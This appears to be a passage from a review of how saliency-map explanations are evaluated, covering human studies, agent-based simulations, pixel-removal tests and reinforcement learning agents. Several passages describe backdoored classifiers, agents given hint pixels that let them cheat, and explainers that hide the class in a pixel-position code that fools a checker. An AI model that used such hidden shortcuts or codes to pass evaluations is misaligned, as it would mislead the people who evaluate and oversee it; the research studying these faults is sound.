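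The average and median ratings given for SmoothGrad with scrambled labels can't both be right. A median of 2 means that at least half the ratings were 2 or more, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so the average must be at least 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may have been swapped. Whichever figure is wrong, participants clearly rejected this classifier.

They also rejected the classifier with random output weights and the one that received unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they rejected the classifier mainly because its predictions were wrong and rarely because of the maps.

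Maps should matter most for the background fault, but the results there were mixed. Most participants said the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty classifier an average of 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the normal one, respectively, but some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty classifier slightly higher on average than the normal one.

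Even the lower ratings may not be due to the maps, because the study had no group without them. The photographs had artificial backgrounds, and someone who noticed that every beagle was in a canyon might have become suspicious without seeing a map. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that their participants could recognise a wrong breed, and that people might depend more on maps for images they know less about.

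The study's tests without people suggest that maps do contain evidence of the background fault. The researchers trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, with all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. It classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when they contained no animal. For all 15 methods tested, the maps closely resembled a reference map that marked only the background, with an SSIM between 0.78 and 0.98.

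Wrong labels changed the maps much less. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the map for a mislabelled training image looked much like the map from a classifier that had learned the image's correct label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 between the two. This fault was milder than the one in the study with people, where all the labels were scrambled.

### The same test with agents

Chen and colleagues repeated part of this study with agents, using only the scrambled-label fault. Agents given photographs and the base model's predictions were right more than 95% of the time. Agents given photographs and saliency maps, such as gradient or Integrated Gradients maps, were right 50% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Changing the architecture didn't help. The researchers also looked at the maps and couldn't see why they would reveal the fault.

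This matches what people did, and for the same reason. A classifier trained on scrambled labels gets most breeds wrong, so the fault is clear from its predictions. That makes this fault a poor test of saliency maps. The background fault would have been a better one, but the original code wasn't available and Chen and colleagues couldn't recreate it.

No agent received both the map and the prediction, so the experiment can't show whether a map adds anything to a prediction. The prediction alone gave over 95%, which left little room for improvement.

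The agents' design and training may also have limited their performance. They used late fusion, with separate ResNet-50 branches for the map and the photograph, instead of the stacked channels that the paper recommends, so they couldn't easily compare the two in detail. If the branches were pretrained on photographs, as is common, the map branch was also poorly suited to its input. The agents trained for only ten passes through the data.

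The maps may contain usable information, since gradient maps changed clearly in the 2018 label tests when a network learned from scrambled labels. However, two sound classifiers can also produce different maps for the same photograph, so an agent has to find something that maps from faulty classifiers share and maps from sound ones lack. This is much harder than noticing a change between two maps.

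### Faults that people aren't told about

A tester who suspects a particular fault knows what to look for in a map. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the tester has no such suspicion. They asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. Some classifiers relied on a misleading cue in the image, and one group of participants was told to expect such cues.

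Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These were the median ratings:

| Information | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
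| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV suits a warned user because it scores each concept separately, so the user can look up the suspicious one. SmoothGrad helped a little, lowering the median for the faulty classifier to 3 from 4 with predictions alone, but the warning made no further difference.

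Maps can also suggest a fault that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues added a small text tag to all the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They called a classifier faulty if adding the tag to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the tagged class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared gradient maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag:

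| Images | Faulty classifier | Normal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The figures are SSIM scores, so higher values mean a closer match. The normal classifiers largely ignored the tag, but their maps matched the ideal almost as well as the faulty classifiers' maps did, and better for dogs. A tester who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could easily mistake a normal classifier for a faulty one. The tag's sharp edges may be part of the reason the maps highlight it.

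The maps did worse when the cue was a blurred background, which has no sharp edges of its own, and the match for the faulty classifiers was only 0.13 to 0.29.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Researchers can also test whether a map helps people predict the base model's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people 14 photographs and asked whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples with the classifier's results. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Nobody saw a map of the photograph itself, because the aim was to test whether people could apply what they had learned to a new image.

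People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. This 5.6-point difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). LIME's gain on the furniture question was larger, at 20.8 points, but people could almost read the answer to that question from the sign of one score.

The 60.7% score is lower than the 71% that anyone would have scored by always answering "yes", because the classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly. Participants didn't know this proportion, and they also overestimated the classifier's accuracy, predicting that it would be right in 67% of cases when it was right in only 43%. Even with maps, they correctly predicted only 44% of the animals it missed and 49% of its false detections.

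The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier used. With maps, 84% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without maps. People with maps mentioned background and colour less often. This could be a disadvantage if the classifier depends on lighting or contrast, which are properties of the whole image and don't show up as a bright region.

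In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people two tasks closer to a developer's work. In the first, participants chose which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. One model had learned to detect trains and buses, and the other, trained on mislabelled data, had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Some participants saw saliency maps only for the 32 practice examples, and others also saw them for the test images.

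The researchers also made artificial "oracle" maps that followed simple rules. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the right answer.

| Maps | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
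| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the study had only 42 usable participants, about six per group, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Even the 12-point gain from SmoothGrad during practice, twice the effect that Alqaraawi and colleagues found, was not significant.

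The oracle maps contained the answer to every question in the first task, but people who had them throughout were right only 75.6% of the time. Their descriptions of what the maps meant varied widely.

Maps may also have distracted people from a simpler pattern. In the second task, blurring didn't change the model's answer when that answer was "no train or bus". Among people without maps, 83% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those shown SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. The 83% represents only about five people, so the finding needs to be repeated in a larger study.

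In a larger study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 graduates in information technology three photographs from an ImageNet class, with maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Participants estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 would classify correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM's lead was statistically significant but small.

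Participants also predicted which of six other photographs the classifier would get right. They were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM, 39% with guided backpropagation and 40% with LIME. ResNet-50 classifies roughly 76% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, a participant who always answered "right" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

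No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the maps helped. Guided backpropagation did almost as well as Grad-CAM, although its maps barely depend on the network's upper layers. Participants may have taken much of their information from the photographs.

The three groups reported similar trust and satisfaction. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, which included faithfulness and simplicity, but people performed best with Grad-CAM. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it seems understandable, whether it reflects the model's computation, and whether it helps someone achieve a goal. The ratings by 65 students of maps from adversarially trained models mainly concern whether the maps seem understandable.

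### Why agents and people differ

Practice doesn't fully explain the difference between agents and people. The furniture agents had up to 1,000 training examples and people had 15, but with only 16 examples, the agent with LIME was already right 94.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for people.

People also bring their own idea of what a score means. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that a longer piece would cost more, and several said they had followed the instructions instead of learning from the feedback. The final study used a shorter description. An agent starts with no such interpretation to unlearn.

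Individual accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for LIME. Many participants worked out how to use the scores, but others never did.

The amount of information matters too. People in the pilot studies struggled when a piece of furniture had three or more features, so the final study used two. A saliency map has tens of thousands of scores, and a person sees only their overall pattern, so an agent may succeed with a map that is useless to people.

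A saliency map can also help a person but not an agent. A person who knows dogs can see at once that a map highlights the grass, but an agent has to learn the difference between dogs and grass from its training data. Chen and colleagues note that where people still learn better than machines, an agent's failure is weak evidence about whether an explanation would help people.

An agent's success is good evidence that the maps contain the information, but the oracle maps show that people may still miss it. An agent's failure is harder to interpret, so a researcher could first put an obvious signal in the maps, such as a bright square for every faulty model, and check that the agent finds it. If it doesn't, the researcher needs to fix the agent or its training before interpreting its results on real maps.

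SimEvals also doesn't check whether an explanation is faithful to the base model. An agent can learn from any pattern that correlates with the right answer, even if the map would mislead a person about what the model used. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing faithfulness and stability separately before showing an explanation to people.

### Maps only during training

Student-teacher tests ask a slightly different question, which is whether explanations help one model learn to imitate another. Chen and colleagues describe a version by Pruthi and colleagues for text, with tasks in sentiment analysis and question answering. The student learns to predict the teacher's outputs, and the value of the explanations is the improvement in its accuracy:

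benefit = accuracy after training with explanations − accuracy after training without them

The student sees explanations only during training. Im and colleagues explain that an explanation of a test example could reveal the teacher's answer, for instance by where it highlights the image. At test time, the student can therefore benefit only from what it has already learned about the teacher. With a linear teacher, one signed gradient map would be enough, because the student could copy the weights and then predict every later score without a map.

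The results of these tests don't necessarily carry over to people. According to Chen and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues' study of people gave significantly different results from their tests with students, which weren't designed to copy what a participant would see. Explanations made little difference in the 2026 tests by Poché and colleagues, where language models could already guess many of a text classifier's answers without them.

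For images, the nearest equivalents are the studies in which people had maps only for the examples. Alqaraawi and colleagues found their gain of 5.6 points this way. In the study by Im and colleagues, 39% of the people who had maps only during practice mentioned comparing a test image with similar examples. Only 6% of those who also had maps at test time mentioned this, and most described reading each new map and drawing a conclusion from it. That habit may have lowered their accuracy. When choosing a model, the group that had SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 31 points lower than the group that had them only during practice, but each group had only about six people, so part of the gap could be chance.

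## Class information in the shape of a map

If a classifier's maps for "giraffe" tend to be tall and its maps for "snake" tend to be flat, a second network could learn to name the class from their outlines alone. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They found it in a popular kind of test for comparing saliency methods, where it can make a good map look bad. For the same reason, an agent can seem to use a map to understand an image when it is only recognising the map's shape.

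### Deletion and insertion

Many tests of faithfulness remove pixels from an image and record how the base model's output changes. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the random-masking method of that name, proposed two such tests. Deletion removes the pixels with the highest saliency scores first and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. The result of each test is the area under its curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

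Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" probability of 0.9, and a program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with those a saliency map ranks highest. With one map, the probability falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed is about 0.19. With another map, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the area is about 0.54. The first map does better because it ranks the pixels the classifier needs near the top.

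The two tests can rank maps differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, which would explain why RISE does best on insertion and the paper's own method does best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from a black image unlike anything in the training data. But deletion also ends with an unnatural image, so this advantage applies mainly to the early part of the curve. When Kim and colleagues tested ten methods on flower photographs with a ResNet-18, different methods scored best on insertion and deletion.

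### Remove and retrain

Deletion can lower the class probability simply because the classifier has never seen images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed.

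Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new classifier:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in the map's favour. These were the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

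| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from plain gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from plain gradients | 10.4% |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared gradients. Both did far better than random, while ordinary SmoothGrad did worse. In Hooker and colleagues' figures, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when they removed only 10% of the pixels. Yet they write that it did worse than random at every fraction removed, as did the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

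A large fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. If accuracy stays high, the map may have missed the important pixels, or, as Hooker and colleagues point out, the remaining pixels may contain the same information as the removed ones. Accuracy may also stay high because of leakage, where the shape of the removed region reveals the class.

### A hole where the object was

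Suppose the task is to tell whether a bright object is on the left or the right. Each image is a row of four pixels, where the object has the value 9 and the background has values from 1 to 5. A perfect map marks the two 9s, and the test replaces them with 0:

| Class | Original image | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 9, 9, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 3, 4 |
| Right | 2, 5, 9, 9 | 2, 5, 0, 0 |

Every object pixel is gone, but a new classifier can still reach 100% accuracy by checking which side has the zeros. ROAR would therefore give the map a poor score, even though the map is perfect. If the test filled the holes with plausible background, the images might become 4, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 5, 3, 1, and neither would show where the object had been.

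A random ranking has no such disadvantage, because the positions of its holes don't depend on the class. This could partly explain why several well-known methods did worse than random in ROAR.

Ordinary deletion carries less of this risk, since the base model hasn't been trained on images with holes. But it may still classify a grey hole in the shape of a bird as a bird.

### Measuring the leak

Rong and colleagues separate the information in the mask from the information in the remaining pixels. They use mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image, then:

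I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

- I(x′;C) is everything the altered image reveals about the class. It limits how accurate the new classifier can be.
- I(C;x′|M) is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. This is the part the test should measure.
- I(C;M) is what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C;M|x′) is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator, because it offsets the mask's information when the mask is hard to make out in the image.

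The equation holds because the class information in the mask and the altered image adds up to the same total in either order. Starting with the mask gives I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M), and starting with the image gives I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′).

In the left-or-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally common. With zeros in the holes, the equation gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the altered image reveals the class completely. With a filling that looks exactly like background, it gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A value between these extremes limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier to a range. If an image contains half a bit about two equally common classes, that range is 75% to 89%.

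Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from masks alone. Each mask showed the positions of the pixels that a map ranked highest, but not their colours. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged by SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 84.5% for a ResNet-18 trained on the full photographs and 10% for guessing.

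They also trained a small network to find the replaced pixels. When these were filled with a fixed colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator was close to zero. These results show that a classifier retrained by ROAR could do very well from the mask alone, but they don't prove that it relies on the mask, since it can also use the remaining pixels.

### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues' own test, remove and debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours add up to 300 and the diagonal ones also add up to 300, the new value is 50 + 25 = 75. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so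 that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

The new filling changed the results on CIFAR-10. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last of four related methods if the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, and first if the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. Leakage would explain this, because it keeps accuracy high in both orders, which hurts a map's rank when the highest-scoring pixels go first and helps it when the lowest-scoring pixels do. With ROAD's filling, the method ranked first in both orders. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it.

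Retraining also changed the ranking much less. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

The evidence from larger photographs is weaker. On Food-101, a dataset of meals, the new filling slightly reduced the agreement between the two orders when the model was not retrained, as in ROAD. Two rankings can also agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps.

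### Later tests and their rankings

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), Park, Seo and colleagues found that ROAR and a retrained version of ROAD barely distinguished between the methods on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and scored all of them below random. If ROAD removes most of the leakage, leakage can't be the only reason for such results. Park and colleagues attribute them to the removal of whole pixels. A pixel keeps all its information until the test removes it, so one informative pixel that remains may be enough to identify the class.

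GOAR subtracts the map from the image instead. It then cleans up the result with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones, before training a new classifier. When Park and colleagues left out the cleaning step, every method again did worse than random, because the new classifier learned to recognise the subtracted patterns. Leakage therefore doesn't require a mask. With the cleaning step, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The design may favour them, since the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image affects the score most.

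In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) avoid leakage by choosing which patches to remove without looking at the image. They fine-tune the base model on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing. Because the patch's position is independent of the class, I(C;M) is 0. They then divide each test image into 16 patches, remove one at a time and record how far the class score drops. A method does well if its attribution scores, summed within each patch, rank the patches in the same order as the drops.

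Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline did best among the methods that work on any model, ahead of Grad-CAM, but its average rank correlation was only 0.25. Signed scores did better than absolute ones for the stronger methods, and SmoothGrad made maps worse. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and so provides its own map, scored 0.797, but it classified 68.4% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50.

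Without the fine-tuning, Grad-CAM and related methods ranked highest. Fine-tuning changes the ranking because it gets the base model used to missing patches. Leakage can't explain the change, since neither version trains a classifier on masks derived from a map. Like occlusion, the test misses evidence that appears twice.

The tests still disagree about which methods are best:

| Test | Protection against leakage | Best results |
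|---|---|---|
| ROAR | None | SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad |
| ROAD | Fills holes from neighbouring pixels | Includes Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad |
| GOAR | Cleans the image with a diffusion model | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad |
| Hesse and colleagues | Removes patches regardless of content | Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline, among general methods |

SmoothGrad did well in ROAD and GOAR, whose main results come from small images, and badly in the other two, which used ImageNet. The choice of images may therefore matter as much as the protection against leakage.

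A different approach is to build a model for which the right map is known. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a planted pattern. A good map for that answer should mark the pattern. To test whether a map does, they replace the pixels it marks with those from a copy of the image without the pattern. No new classifier is trained on the altered images, so none can learn to read the class from the mask's shape. However, a method that finds planted patterns may not do as well on the ordinary evidence in a photograph.

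### Explainers that learn a code

Some explainers are neural networks that learn to produce a map in a single forward pass. One network, the selector, chooses a few pixels from each image. Another, the predictor, receives only those pixels and has to name the class. In methods such as L2X and INVASE, the two networks train together to maximise:

log(probability of the correct class, given the selected pixels) − λ × number of selected pixels

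L2X fixes the number of pixels in advance instead of using the penalty λ. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained it to select just one pixel from each handwritten digit in MNIST, and the predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

The position of a single pixel can encode a digit's class, even though one pixel can't show what the digit looks like. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify a 3 and select a position that it uses only for 3s. The predictor then learns which digit each position stands for. An MNIST image has 784 positions, so selecting one can convey up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues proved that when the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution with a penalty selects at most one pixel.

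ROAR wouldn't expose the code, because its new classifier would train on the same selections and could learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a classifier on images in which each pixel is hidden with probability one half. These masks don't depend on the class, so there is no code to learn. Their explainer, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
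|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The exact figure for L2X is not very informative, because random masks leave about half the pixels visible and EVAL-X's classifier would almost never have been trained on an image with only one visible pixel. But 11.4% is close to guessing, which is what a single pixel should give without a code.

The problem also appeared when the task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. L2X's predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but accuracy was only 54.0% under EVAL-X, and guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57.

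A code can also leave an important input out of the explanation. In one artificial dataset, the sign of one number determined which of the other numbers decided the class. An explainer can omit that number because its choice of the others already reveals the sign. L2X selected the number only 24% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it.

### Control conditions for agents

An agent that receives a saliency map as an extra input channel can learn to read the base model's prediction from the map's shape. Suppose an agent that names animals in photographs is right 80% of the time with the photographs alone and 90% of the time when it also has the base model's maps. The maps may be directing it to the useful pixels. But if the base model is right 90% of the time and the shapes of its maps reveal its predictions, the agent could do equally well by copying those predictions.

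Comparing agents with different inputs can separate these explanations:

| Agent's input | What its accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Image only | How much the agent can learn without the map |
| Map only | How much the map reveals without the image |
| Image and map | How much the two reveal together |
| Image and a map from another image with the same answer | Whether the map has to match the image |

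If the map-only agent does as well as the agent with both inputs, there is no reason to think the pixels under the map mattered. If the agent with both inputs does better than either of the others, it may still be using the map and the photograph as separate clues. Swapped maps help to check this, because they keep any shape typical of the answer but no longer fit the photograph. If the agent is just as accurate with them, it probably isn't relating the map to the pixels beneath it.

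The agents should have the same architecture and number of training examples, which a researcher can arrange by filling the missing channels with a constant. The ResNet-18 that Rong and colleagues trained on masks is in effect a map-only agent, and its accuracy of almost 80% shows how well this control can perform.

Research on language models has a similar problem. To test written explanations of what a unit inside a model responds to, researchers ask another language model whether the marked words in a text fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that checking only whether the central word was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. The paper concludes that a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the explanation.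 The corresponding requirement for an agent with saliency maps is to outperform the image-only agent.

### When the shape is legitimate information

Whether leakage is a fault depends on what the researcher is asking. If the question is whether the marked pixels mattered to the base model, the map's shape is a confounder, and the test has to remove its effect.

If the task is to predict the base model's output, as in one of the SimEvals tasks, the agent can legitimately use the map's shape, and so could a person looking at the map. The agent's success still doesn't show that the map is faithful.

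An agent that has to name the true class can also use the map's shape, provided the map will be available when the agent is in use. The researcher must then compute each map for the class the base model predicts, because a map computed for the correct class may contain the answer, and in practice nobody knows the correct class in advance.

For an agent that looks for faulty base models, the source of the shape matters. If the maps are always bright over a hospital tag, their shape is evidence of the fault. But if the researcher happened to save the faulty models' maps at a lower resolution, the agent could get every answer right by detecting the blur, and it would fail as soon as someone saved all the maps at the same resolution.

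## Saliency maps in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, whereas the agents in the simulated evaluations learned from examples with the right answers attached. For example, an agent playing a video game receives a frame, chooses an action, and gets a reward, such as the points it just scored. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a frame into an action. Because an action can lead to rewards much later, many agents also estimate the total reward still to come. This estimate is called the value of the frame, or the Q-value if it assumes a particular next action. If the Q-values of "left" and "right" are 3 and 5, an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes right.

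Saliency maps have three uses in reinforcement learning. They can explain an agent's choices to people, in which case the agent is the base model. They can be an extra input that directs the agent to useful parts of the frame. They can also shape the agent's training, for example through a reward when the map highlights the right part of the frame.

### Explaining a game-playing agent

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made maps for agents that play 1980s video games. Their method blurs a small area of the latest frame I and measures how much the agent's output changes:

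I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + blurred I ⊙ M

score = ½ × Σ (π(I) − π(I′))², added up over all actions

M is close to 1 at the chosen position and fades to 0 around it. π is the vector of action scores before the softmax. The method blurs around every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 frame needs 256 blurred copies. Replacing the action scores with the agent's value estimate gives a second map, which shows what the agent's forecast of future reward depends on.

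The policy map covers all actions at once, so it doesn't show which action a region favours. It also has the score-shift problem. If a blur raises the scores of all three actions by 1, the map gives that spot a score of 1.5, even though the actions' probabilities haven't changed. Agents that output Q-values have a related problem, because each Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*).

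Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a fault they had planted. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The hints showed the expert's next move for some agents and were random for the others. Both groups played at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because only the agents given the expert's moves relied on the hints.

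They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 35.5% chose the agent that couldn't cheat. After seeing the same videos with maps, 58.1% did. No group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the change may come from a second look. The fault was also easy to show on a map, since the hints were always in the same place and had nothing to do with the game.

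### Checking claims by changing the game

Without a planted fault in the agent, people have to guess what a saliency map means. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues' map barely marked the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats this predictable opponent. But their agent has a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent may know where the ball is from earlier frames. Moving the ball during a game and watching how the paddle responds would be a more direct test.

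Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims based on saliency maps, using versions of the games in which they could change the state directly, for example by moving an enemy.

In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong players dig a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall and scores quickly. Saliency maps are often bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that it faded when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right, so the agent's response seems to depend on where the tunnel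 is. The original map may still be correct for its own frame, in which case the mistake is in the general rule people drew from it.

The next test used Amidar, a maze game in which the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, often because it died early, so the map correctly marked the score as important. However, the score's brightness on the map stayed much the same under all four changes. The change in brightness was only weakly correlated with the change in reward, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27, so a viewer couldn't have used the map to tell which change would do the most harm.

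In the same game, enemies seemed to become brighter in the saliency maps as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for danger, but measurements mostly did not show this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation in that direction, at −0.275, and another showed a weaker one in the opposite direction. (The paper also prints −0.298 for a third enemy, which doesn't fit its p-value of 0.35 and is probably a misprint for −0.030.) When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

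They conclude that maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man is a good example of exploration. Their maps suggested that a weak agent wasn't tracking the ghosts that chase it, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

### Which moments people see

People can find it hard to match a saliency map to the gameplay it came from. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of whole objects by painting over one object at a time and recording the change in the Q-value. They showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man, each followed by three maps, and asked whether the maps came from that clip. People answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

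An agent also plays thousands of frames, so someone has to choose which ones to show. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared the effect of this choice with the effect of adding maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one with the normal reward, one that earned points only for eating power pills, and one that lost points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched video summaries of the agents, each built around five moments.

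For half of the participants, the program picked moments at random from the agent's play. For the rest, it picked varied moments at which the agent's Q-values differed most between actions, meaning that the choice of action mattered. Half of each group also saw LRP maps laid over the video. Participants chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. For each of the three pairs of agents, they also judged which agent played better.

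| Moments shown | Maps | Object score | Correct comparisons | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The satisfaction ratings are for the object task. Showing important moments raised the object score significantly, with or without maps. It also raised the share of correct comparisons, but this increase was significant only among people without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either task. The result closest to significance was a rise from 54% to 65% for random moments (p = 0.062).

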